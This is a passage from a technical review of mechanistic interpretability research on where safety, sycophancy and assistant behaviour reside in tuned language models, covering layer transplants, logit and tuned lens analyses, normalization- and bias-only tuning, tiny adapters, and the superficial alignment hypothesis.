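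According to one judge, language tuning raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 46.0% to 53.9%, while the safety model's rate was 24.2%. Replacing the language-tuned model's middle 20 layers (all but the bottom eight and top four) with the safety model's lowered its rate to 31.5%, which closed about 75% of the gap between the two models. But those layers make up 63% of the layers in the network, so this is only weak evidence that safety training acts mainly in the middle.

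The researchers then chose layers by weight change. For each of the two tuned models, they calculated each layer's share by dividing its relative change by the sum over all layers. They took each layer from the model where its share was clearly larger, or averaged the two models' weights if the shares were close. The safety model generally had larger shares in the middle layers, though less clearly when compared with the Bengali and Swahili models.

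This more elaborate method produced an unsafe rate of 31.4%, almost the same as the fixed swap's. A second judge found a larger advantage, with unsafe rates of 18.7% for this method and 21.2% for the fixed swap. In samples of 50 prompts per language, the first judge agreed with human labels 77% of the time and the second 85.5%, so neither result is precise. Weight change seems to be at best a modest guide to which layers to transfer.

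A transplant also can't transfer an improvement that the donor model lacks. When Shin and Hwang repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, English safety training didn't help in Swahili. The first judge rated 75.8% of the safety model's answers unsafe, compared with 72.9% before training, and the hybrids were no safer.

### Five layers that reduce sycophancy

The narrowest successful transplant comes from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which trained the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B with DPO in two ways, using the same preference data. Ordinary DPO made the model more likely to change its answer when a user challenged it. The second version penalized the model when its preference between two responses relied on a "sycophancy direction" in the residual stream after layer 17 of 32. It kept the benefits of DPO with almost no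 increase in sycophancy.

Fel and colleagues then copied layers from the penalized model into the ordinary DPO model. A single layer recovered at most 20% of the reduction in sycophancy, while five adjacent layers recovered up to 76%. The best groups ended at layer 17 or 18, where the two models' weights also differed most. Single layers after layer 17 recovered nothing. Average accuracy on six benchmarks stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary DPO model's.

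This is strong evidence that changing a small group of layers can be enough to reduce sycophancy. But the researchers chose where to apply the penalty, and that choice may have determined which layers changed. Repeating the experiment with the penalty at another layer would show whether the effective layers change too. The five layers do overlap with layers 12 to 17 of OLMo-2-7B, where Gupta and colleagues found that attention patterns transferred susceptibility to suggested answers.

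Models with similar average rates of sycophancy can also give in on different questions. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages on moral questions. They gave each model a prewritten first answer, had the user dispute it, and recorded the questions on which the model changed its verdict. For Tülu-3 8B, using its own DPO checkpoint to predict these questions removed 85% of the error left after accounting for the checkpoint's behaviour without pressure. Using another model tuned from the same base removed only 19%. A hybrid that recovers three-quarters of the average reduction in sycophancy might therefore give in on different questions from the penalized model.

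## At what depth do the predictions of base and tuned models diverge?

The next-token predictions of tuned models often settle later in the network than those of base models. The delay is clear in the Qwen models and slight in Mistral. A tuned model's predictions can still differ from its base's in the early layers, because the delay only reflects how late each model reaches its own final prediction.

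### The logit lens

Most of the transplants measured only the finished output. To follow a prediction through the network, researchers decode the hidden state after every layer. If *h*ₗ is the residual stream after layer *l* and W is the matrix of the output head, the model computes its final logits as:

final logits = Norm(*h*ₗ + everything the later layers add) · W

The logit lens leaves out the later layers' additions:

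LogitLens(*h*ₗ) = Norm(*h*ₗ) · W

The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities, as it does at the output. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied this method to a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The earliest layers often decoded to nonsense and later ones to words of the right part of speech. Many predictions came close to the final one long before the last layer. The method can work because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so the network tends to use the same coordinates throughout.

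Some models' coordinates are less stable. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens in GPT-Neo-2.7B. The lens's average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

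### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' alternative, the tuned lens, converts each hidden state into the form that the output head expects before decoding it:

TunedLens(*h*ₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ)

The matrix Aₗ corrects for coordinates that drift from layer to layer, and the vector *b*ₗ stands in for what the later layers add on average. The researchers freeze the model and train a separate A and *b* for each layer to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final prediction *p* and the decoded prediction *q*:

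KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* · ln(*p*/*q*)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the correct next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model hasn't learned.

A tuned lens trained on a base model also works on its fine-tuned version. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, its chat-tuned version, then used both to decode Vicuna. They found no significant difference between the lenses on a set of assistant conversations. On pretraining-style text, the LLaMA lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. Instruction tuning therefore largely preserved how Vicuna's layers encode predictions, although the predictions themselves may have changed.

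### Why early readings can mislead

When a middle layer's prediction differs from the final one, the cause may be the decoder rather than the model. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) decoded block 15 of Mistral 7B with the model's own output head, and the top token matched the full model's choice 5.5% of the time. A head trained for that block matched it 30.2% of the time, so the block already contained some of the information in a form that the original head couldn't use.

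Information can also affect the answer before the logit lens can detect it, as the user's opinion did in the sycophancy experiments. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeats the rare word "plasma" from earlier in the text, but the word ranks low at the final position until the very last layers. The model keeps a representation of "plasma" at the earlier position and retrieves it late.

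*PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, so even a clear reading there may not hold in later layers. The tuned lens reduces the decoding problem but doesn't remove the other two problems. The lens may also pick up a cue that predicts the final answer but that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by removing the directions that most influenced the lens, and found that these directions also tended to strongly influence the model's output.

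### Differing from the base model and settling on an answer

Suppose a base model and a tuned model with three layers each receive "Name the capital of France." The base model tends to continue with another request, starting with "Name", while the tuned model answers "Paris". Decoding each layer might give these probabilities:

| Layer | Base: Paris / The / Name | Tuned: Paris / The / Name |
|---|---|---|
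| 1 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 |
| 3 (final) | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 |

We can measure the distance between the two models' predictions at the same layer, or between a model's prediction at one layer and its final prediction. For layer 2 of the tuned model, the second distance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.59 nats.

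| Layer | Tuned model to base model | Base model to its own final | Tuned model to its own final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

At layer 1 the models make identical predictions, but the tuned model's prediction is 0.70 nats farther from its own final prediction than the base model's is, entirely because of later layers. A gap in distance to the final prediction at some layer therefore doesn't show that tuning changed anything at or before that layer. Two models could also differ from layer 1 onwards and still settle on their final predictions at the same depth.

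Predictions usually change much more from one layer to the next than from a base model to its tuned version. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte between the outputs of 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. The median between adjacent layers, decoded with the logit lens, was 3.0 bits per byte across 50 models, though some of that must come from decoding errors.

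### The convergence gap in six model pairs

Zhou measured how far each layer's prediction is from the model's final prediction. The *convergence gap* is this distance in the tuned model minus the distance in the base model. Zhou tested base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, OLMo-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Each base model received plain text, and each tuned model received text in its chat template. Compared with the base models, the tuned models stayed farther from their final predictions until later in the network.

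Greater confidence could produce such a gap by itself. If a middle layer gives two tokens equal probability, its divergence is 0.02 nats from a final prediction of 60% and 40%, but 0.83 nats from one of 95% and 5%. Tuned models tend to be more confident. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the Tülu 3 checkpoints more than 22,000 short factual questions and measured the entropy, or spread, of the prediction for the first answer token. Entropy fell from 3.63 nats in the base model to 2.82 after SFT, 2.15 after DPO and 1.94 after reinforcement learning.

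Zhou therefore compared only token positions where the two models' final predictions had similar top-token probability, entropy, and margin between the top two tokens. At least 79.6% of positions had a match, and the matched groups differed by at most 0.057 standard deviations on any of these measures. The tuned models' late layers were still farther from the final prediction, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens. The logit lens's known bias is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

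Zhou ran two further checks that don't use the final distribution. The first compared each layer's prediction with the next layer's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The second counted how often the top token still changed after a given layer. In both checks, the tuned models' predictions again changed more in the late layers than the base models' did. The base and tuned models read the same preceding text, so differences between their answers couldn't have caused this effect.

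### How much comes from the chat template?

To separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt format, Zhou had the tuned models write answers in their chat format, then ran those answers through three setups: the base model with plain text, the tuned model with its chat template, and the tuned model with plain text. Zhou also repeated this with text written by the base models. The table shows how much farther the tuned model was from its final prediction than the base model was from its own, measured in nats with the logit lens. The last column includes only positions where the final predictions matched.

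| Who wrote the text | Tuned model's format | Gap | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | Chat template | +1.181 | +0.548 |
| Tuned model | Plain text | +0.549 | +0.202 |
| Base model | Chat template | +0.610 | +0.025 |
| Base model | Plain text | +0.429 | +0.012 |

Removing the template cut the gap by more than half on text written by the tuned models. The remaining gap must come from the weights, since both models then received the same input. The replay covered only four of the six pairs.

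The results on base-written text limit the conclusion more than the template does. After matching, both gaps were close to zero. The 95% interval for the chat version runs from −0.183 to +0.233, which excludes a gap as large as the one on tuned-written text. Zhou gives this test less weight because the matching was less even, with differences of up to 0.155 standard deviations. Still, the evidence that predictions settle late independently of greater confidence applies mainly to the kind of text an assistant would write.

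### Other comparisons of base and chat models

Two other teams found that tuned Qwen models settle on their predictions at later layers than base models do. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, studied whether a model could save time by stopping before its last layer. They measured the cosine similarity between the logits decoded from each layer of Qwen3-4B and the final logits. The instruction-tuned version came to resemble its final output at a later layer than the base version did. This may not be specific to alignment, because Wei and colleagues also found that the middle layers of Pythia-12B became less similar to the output over the course of pretraining.

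Huang and colleagues recorded the layer from which the final top token remains ranked first. They measured this for factual answers that the models gave with at least 95% confidence, and averaged the results separately for correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Layers | Base: correct / wrong | Tuned: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.2 / 27.9 | 27.3 / 28.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 31.6 / 32.1 | 35.4 / 35.3 |

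The tuned Qwen model's predictions settled more than three layers later than its base model's, while those of the two Mistral models settled at nearly the same depth. Selecting confident answers makes the final predictions more alike, much as Zhou's matching does, but it also excludes most of what the models generate. The preprint also has inconsistencies. Mistral's factual accuracy is lower after tuning in the main results but higher on both sets of questions in a breakdown by dataset.

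The same experiment suggests that the two models' predictions can already differ near the middle of the network, more than ten layers before either model's top token settles. At layer 16, the tuned model's predictions had lower entropy than the base model's by 2.72 standard deviations. The logit lens is less reliable there than near the output, and a difference in entropy doesn't show that the models predict different words. It could, however, contribute to the convergence gap, because a middle layer that concentrates probability on the wrong token is farther from the final prediction than one that spreads it over many tokens.

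### Exchanging MLPs between the models

Zhou also tested which layers delay the tuned models by exchanging MLP blocks in early, middle and late windows while every version read the same text. DeepSeek was left out, because its MLPs depend on how the model routes tokens among them. After each exchange, Zhou measured the change in distance between the last 20% of layers and the hybrid's own final prediction. Late windows had the largest effects:

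| Base/tuned pair | Late layers exchanged | Tuned MLPs in the base model | Base MLPs in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20–33 | +0.609 | −0.822 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22–35 | +0.491 | −1.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19–31 | +0.310 | −0.291 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19–31 | +0.181 | −0.142 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 19–31 | +0.115 | −0.273 |
| Average | | +0.341 | −0.509 |

In all five pairs, putting the tuned model's late MLPs into the base model made its predictions settle later, and putting the base model's late MLPs into the tuned model made its predictions settle earlier. In the same follow-up, random changes of matched size in the late layers raised the distance by only 0.003 nats, while the tuned MLPs raised it by 0.327, so disturbing the late layers isn't enough to cause the delay. Tuned MLPs may have a smaller effect in the base model because late changes often depend on the tuned model's earlier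 layers, which the base model lacks.

However, the comparison between windows favours the late one. In a 32-layer model, the last 20% of layers lie inside the late window, so exchanging the late MLPs directly alters the layers being measured, while early and middle MLPs can affect them only indirectly.

A rerun with six overlapping windows, on 600 prompts, weakened the result further. Putting the full late window of tuned MLPs into the base models raised the distance by only 0.070 nats, with an interval from −0.048 to +0.189. The reverse exchange had a clearer effect, lowering the distance by 0.625 nats (0.201 to 1.076). But restoring base MLPs just before the late window also lowered it by 0.384 nats, about as much as restoring only part of the late window did (0.347 to 0.443). When Zhou measured the distance in the exchanged layers, the earlier window had the larger effect, −2.674 compared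 with −1.605 for the late one. Earlier predictions usually start farther from the final one and so can change more, but Zhou acknowledges that the results don't support a sharp boundary at the late layers.

Zhou exchanged only MLPs, so the experiment can't show whether exchanging late attention blocks would have had a similar effect. The study is also a single-author preprint, so it helps that other teams found the same delay in Qwen, though their results don't support locating it in the MLPs.

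### Restoring late base MLPs in Gemma

For one pair, Gemma 3 4B, Zhou let the tuned model write complete answers with its late MLPs replaced by the base model's. Its replies became less like an assistant's, and it followed format instructions less often:

| Test | Tuned model | With late base MLPs | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant-style score | 4.733 | 3.929 | 225 |
| Format compliance | 0.574 | 0.412 | 68 |
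| MMLU accuracy | 0.517 | 0.483 | 60 |
| Reasoning, exact answers | 0.850 | 0.925 | 40 |

In direct comparisons of assistant style, the unmodified model won 94.7% of the time. The hybrid answered two fewer MMLU questions correctly and three more reasoning problems. The loss of style is much clearer than any loss of knowledge, but the knowledge test has only 60 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points and a moderate loss could go unnoticed.

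Zhou selected Gemma in advance because its response to the transplants was especially clear, and doesn't claim that other model families would behave the same way. Across all five pairs, the behavioural results were noisier when tuned MLPs went into the base model. Late MLPs therefore seem necessary for much of Gemma's assistant style, but the evidence that they can produce it in a base model is weaker.

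## Can normalization, bias and embedding parameters alone align a model?

Nobody has yet shown that training only the normalization parameters or only the embeddings can turn a modern base model into a general chat assistant. Most experiments on attention and MLPs leave out the normalization gains, any biases, the token embeddings and the output head. Training only a small set of parameters can bring much of the improvement of full training on classification and mathematics, but the closest tests on generative models involve images or mathematics problems.

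### What each group can do

In a Llama-style model, the normalization step divides the residual vector *h* by its root-mean-square size before applying the gains *g* (⊙ means entry by entry):

Norm(*h*) = *g* ⊙ *h* / √(mean of *h*²)

BERT and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ and adds a bias *b*:

LayerNorm(*h*) = *g* ⊙ (*h* − μ)/σ + *b*

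Raising one normalization gain enlarges one dimension of the normalized vector for every matrix that takes it as input. Scaling the matching column in each of those matrices would have exactly the same effect, so changing gains can't achieve anything that changing the attention, MLP and output weights couldn't.

A bias adds the same vector *s* at every position, *h*′ = *h* + *s*. Suppose one dimension has the value 1 when the user has asked for a list and 0 otherwise. Doubling its normalization gain gives 2 and 0, which strengthens the signal only where it was already present. Adding a bias of 1 gives 2 and 1, which also pushes the model towards lists when the user hasn't asked for one. Neither change can create this distinction if the base model doesn't already make it.

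Changing a token's input embedding affects the model's output only for text that contains that token. In the output head, token *v* has its own row *w*ᵥ, and its logit is *w*ᵥ · Norm(*h*). Changing this row changes the token's logit but not the hidden states for a given text.

Llama-3.1-8B has two normalization steps per layer and one before the output head, which gives it 65 × 4,096 = 266,240 gains, or 0.0033% of its parameters. Adding one vector per layer would take about half as many parameters, 131,072. The embeddings and the output head are each nearly 2,000 times larger than all the gains together.

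### Biases and LayerNorm in BERT

The idea comes from classification, where BitFit, an early method, trains only a model's biases. In *LayerNorm*, ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024) compared BitFit with training only LayerNorm parameters in BERT-large, using GLUE, a collection of sentence tasks such as judging sentiment or spotting paraphrases. The averages below are calculated from the nine test scores.

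| Trained parameters | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 333,581,314 | 80.9 |
| Biases (BitFit) | 274,434 | 79.9 |
| LayerNorm | 51,202 | 79.2 |
| Random selection | 51,202 | 75.7 |

Training only the LayerNorm parameters clearly works better than training a random set of the same size, but the random set also comes within about five points of full training. Much of the success therefore does not depend on which parameters the researchers chose. ValizadehAslani and Liang found no significant difference between training LayerNorm and training biases, but they used a statistical test that did not pair the scores by task. Training biases gave higher scores on eight of the nine tasks.

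The parameter counts also seem to include a new classifier, which a chat model doesn't get. BERT-large has 24 layers and is 1,024 numbers wide, so the gains and biases of one LayerNorm per layer come to 49,152 parameters. The remaining 2,050 match the size of a two-way classifier. A classifier trained from scratch can learn a task's labels, but a chat model has to produce its answer through its existing output head.

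Qi, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models*, extended the test to text generation with GPT-2 medium, training a separate copy for each task. For descriptions written from tables of facts, training only LayerNorm, 0.03% of the parameters, gave a BLEU score (a measure of word overlap with reference texts) of 64.1, compared with 65.1 for full training. On dialogue summaries, a similar overlap score was 42.8 with LayerNorm, 39.3 with biases and 44.7 with full training. LayerNorm did better than biases on the summaries and about equally well on the descriptions, so the small advantage of biases in BERT isn't a general rule.

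### Training only the gains of larger models

The closest experiment to alignment by normalization alone is *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention* (2023), in which Zhao, Tu and colleagues taught language models to talk about images. They connected an image encoder to five language models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trained the connector, and then fine-tuned on 80,000 image-text pairs that included conversations, descriptions and reasoning.

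Their main "LayerNorm" method also trains the connector, the embeddings and the output head, for a total of 3.78% of the parameters at 7B. A simplified version trains only the gains, about 0.004% of the parameters. The table compares this simplified version with full fine-tuning on image captions (Flickr30k), questions about image content (the perception part of MME) and yes/no questions about which objects are present (POPE, averaged over its three versions).

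| Language model | Captions: full / gains | MME: full / gains | POPE: full / gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 34.6 / 46.2 | 625 / 721 | 72.3 / 64.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6 / 46.9 | 661 / 543 | 58.9 / 51.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 26.7 / 41.6 | 805 / 372 | 62.7 / 53.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.3 / 43.0 | 402 / 403 | 51.6 / 56.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 41.8 / 40.2 | 623 / 824 | 65.6 / 72.8 |

The results are too uneven to say that training only the gains matches full training. At 7B, it produced better captions but worse answers to yes/no questions, and two of the three POPE scores are close to the 50 expected from guessing. The researchers also chose each method's learning rate by its caption score, so different learning rates might have done better on the other tests.

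Two of the five models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, were base models, so training their gains on conversations is a kind of instruction tuning. But the benchmarks measure image understanding, so they can't show whether either model became a useful assistant in text conversations.

Training only the normalization parameters helped much less in an experiment with reinforcement learning. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 17,400 mathematics problems. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.5 to 41.8 with only the normalization parameters trained, to 42.5 with LoRA and to 44.9 with full training. Training the normalization parameters, 0.0035% of the total, therefore produced about 30% of the improvement from full training.

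Yin and colleagues conclude that training so few parameters gives too little capacity for complex reasoning, and they list normalization tuning among the methods whose performance collapses, although its score rose slightly. IA³, which trains vectors that rescale keys, values and MLP units, did collapse, from 40.5 to 22.3. Too little capacity can't explain that drop, because leaving the vectors unchanged would have kept the score at 40.5, so the training itself must have gone wrong.

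The learning rate may also have limited normalization tuning, since training a small set of parameters often requires a much higher one. Every method in the main comparison used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for 1,024 steps. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a gain could change by only about 0.01 in total.

### One added vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did use larger steps. They froze four models, added one vector to the residual stream at the end of each layer, and trained the vectors with reinforcement learning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors' learning rate was 1,000 times the rate for full training. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training on GSM8K's training problems.

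| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

For the Llama base model, training 131,072 parameters produced 92% of the gain from full training. But the starting score of 1% is a poor measure of what the model could already do, because the scoring accepts only answers inside a particular box command. A base model that solves a problem and writes the answer in plain text gets no credit. Some of the gain must therefore come from learning to finish the problem and present the answer properly. This is close to what instruction tuning is for, but it makes the vectors' effect on reasoning hard to judge.

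On MATH, a harder set of problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.4% with the vectors and 44.5% with full training. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters prevents overfitting. Poor settings may also have lowered the full-training score, since they acknowledge trying only a narrow range.

A fixed vector has a clear limit, because it can't add one thing at a question and another at an equation. LoRA can, since its addition depends on the current state. In this study the researchers applied LoRA to the MLP down matrix:

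*h*′ = *h* + BA*h*(MLP)

Here *h*(MLP) is the activity of the MLP's hidden units, and A and B are the trained matrices. LoRA closed more than half of the gap to full training in the three models where the vectors fell short on GSM8K. On MATH, LoRA still left Llama-3.1-8B three points behind full training, although the paper claims that LoRA always closes the gap.

Two of the vectors have fairly simple effects. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that the last layer's vector mostly changes the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. This is expected, because a constant vector at that depth raises the logits of much the same tokens at every position. The vector one layer earlier leaves attention patterns largely unchanged and works through the last MLP and the output head, making procedural words more likely, along with symbols that structure a solution.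 The vectors also transferred to other models in the same family.

### Thirteen numbers spread across every layer

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W as follows:

1. Find the strongest directions along which W transforms its input, using a singular value decomposition. Keep the top two, with input directions V, output directions U and strengths S.
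2. Draw small random matrices Pᵢ that stay fixed.
3. Train only the numbers *v*ᵢ that weight them:

   W′ = W + US(Σ *v*ᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ

4. Use the same numbers for several matrices.

Qwen2.5-7B has seven attention and MLP weight matrices in each of its 28 layers, or 196 in total. An update with 13 trained parameters uses each one to adjust about 15 of these matrices. The update takes up only 26 bytes but changes attention and MLP weights throughout the network, so the number of trained parameters can't be used to judge how local a change is.

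The main tests used reinforcement learning on 8,523 difficult mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | Smallest adapter | Larger adapter | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 55.2 |
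| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 59.5 |

For the 7B Instruct model, training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. The untrained and full-training scores come from another team's paper, so the runs may differ in more than the number of trained parameters.

The best-known result needs more caution because its reported baseline is inconsistent. Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters on GSM8K raised the 7B Instruct model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. But their benchmark comparison lists the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and the 3B model at 76.0%. If 88.2% is the right starting point, the gain is about 3 points rather than 15.

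Supervised training did much worse at this size, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a supervised model has to imitate every token of an example, including details that don't matter, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer. If so, the result may not extend to instruction tuning, which is supervised. Llama models also improved less than Qwen models, and barely at all with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems.

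More trainable parameters don't always help. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that LoRA's performance in this kind of reinforcement learning was stable across low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones.

### Training the output head first

The output head can change a model's choice of words directly, and researchers sometimes retrain it alone as a test of superficial knowledge. Akiyoshi Tomihari's *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* explains why this may be a poor way to learn from rewards. Suppose the model writes token *y* in one context, with final hidden state φ₁, and receives reward *r*. If only the head is trained, with learning rate η, a single step changes the logits in another context, with state φ₂, by:

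Δ*z* = η*r*(φ₁ · φ₂)(*e*(*y*) − *p*)

Here *e*(*y*) is 1 for token *y* and 0 for every other token, and *p* is the model's prediction in the first context. When the two states point in similar directions, φ₁ · φ₂ is positive, and rewarding *y* in one context makes *y* more likely in the other, whether or not it belongs there. The states in Pythia-2.8B pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.61.

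Tomihari tuned Pythia-2.8B on instructions, then trained it with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using a separate model to score the answers. In ordinary training, the head approached its final values sooner than any other part. The measure divides each part's change by that part's total change, so it doesn't show which part changed most.

Training only the head in the first stage improved the reward very little. The faster learning came only in the second stage, when he trained the whole model. The head's overall size hardly changed. The rows that moved most in the first stage were mostly for structural tokens, such as the end-of-text marker and the line break, while ordinary training moved rows for words such as "bringing" and "Several". The classifier-first runs seem to have had an extra round of training, which could account for part of their lead. The weak first stage is more informative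 about whether training the head alone is enough.

### Why a small change can be enough

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, far too few to store methods for solving mathematics problems. The model must already have had those methods, and training made it use them more reliably. This argument is weaker for larger sets of parameters. Sinii and colleagues adopt the working assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features, but 131,072 numbers can store a lot of information, and the many nonlinear layers that follow a vector added early may turn it into new features.

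As with training a single layer, success from training only gains, vectors or tiny adapters doesn't show that ordinary tuning works through them. Full training could double the list signal by changing an earlier MLP instead of the gain. Reinforcement learning on an Instruct model also starts after most of the alignment is done, so it can't show where that earlier training changed the model.

To test this, researchers would have to reset only the gains or embeddings of a fully tuned model to their base values and see what behaviour is lost. Laubrock came close by swapping the embeddings, and the output head with its normalization. These swaps rarely had much effect on his scores, so most of the difference he measured in those models must lie in the layers between the embeddings and the output head.

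## Is alignment only a change of style and format?

The success of tiny updates in mathematics fits a much broader claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, propose that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". (The Zhou behind the transplant and convergence-gap experiments is a different researcher.)

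The hypothesis combines three claims:

- A small amount of data is enough to align a model.
- Alignment changes the model's outputs mainly in style.
- Alignment adds no new knowledge or ability.

Each claim could be true without the others. A model might learn a new fact from one example, which would fit the first claim and contradict the third. Conversely, it might need a million examples to learn a purely stylistic habit. The claims are well supported for conversational manner and refusals, but less so for mathematics and new facts. None of the three is about layers, so even if all were true, the change could be anywhere in the network.

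### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues used only supervised training to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from forums and how-to sites, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

In 2023, crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. All of these assistants are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

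| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or judged equal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% |

The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. More data of the same kind didn't help. When the researchers trained 7B models on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT rated their replies about equally helpful. But adding 30 conversations, a new kind of example, raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

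This supports the first claim for answers that people like to read. It is weak evidence for the third, because a preference between two answers doesn't show where their knowledge came from, and the study didn't compare LIMA with untuned LLaMA. The thousand examples also left gaps in LIMA's behaviour. Only 13 involved harmful or toxic requests, and LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

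### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the claim about style by comparing the two models token by token:

1. The tuned model answers a prompt, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model reads the prompt and the tuned model's answer so far, then ranks every possible next token.
3. The researchers record the base model's rank for the token that the tuned model chose.

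They call a position *unshifted* if the rank is 1, *marginal* if it is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if it is 4 or more. Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted, although the paper elsewhere gives 5% to 7% shifted for three pairs of 7B models.

The shifted tokens were often words such as "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To", which introduce a caveat, a refusal or a list. Factual words were mostly unshifted. In one answer about dogs, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length first. The differences were largest at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's tokens had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions.

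The 77.7% figure needs a baseline. Grammar and the preceding words determine many tokens in any fluent text, so two unrelated language models would also agree often. Comparing two separately pretrained base models in the same way would show how much of the agreement is specific to a base model and its tuned version.

### How one token can redirect an answer

This test always gives the base model the tuned model's words. The result therefore shows how well the base model can continue the tuned model's answer, which it might never have started by itself.

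Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. The tuned model writes a 20-token refusal that starts with "Sorry", while the base model would have started with "First" and given instructions. Once "Sorry" is in place, the base model might predict the other 19 tokens correctly. The test would then find 95% agreement, although one model refuses and the other complies.

Small differences also compound quickly. If the base model matched each token independently with probability 0.777, it would reproduce the first ten tokens of the tuned answer only 0.777¹⁰, or about 8%, of the time. On average, the first difference would come at token 1/(1 − 0.777), or about 4.5. Since shifts are in practice concentrated at the start, the two answers would probably diverge even sooner.

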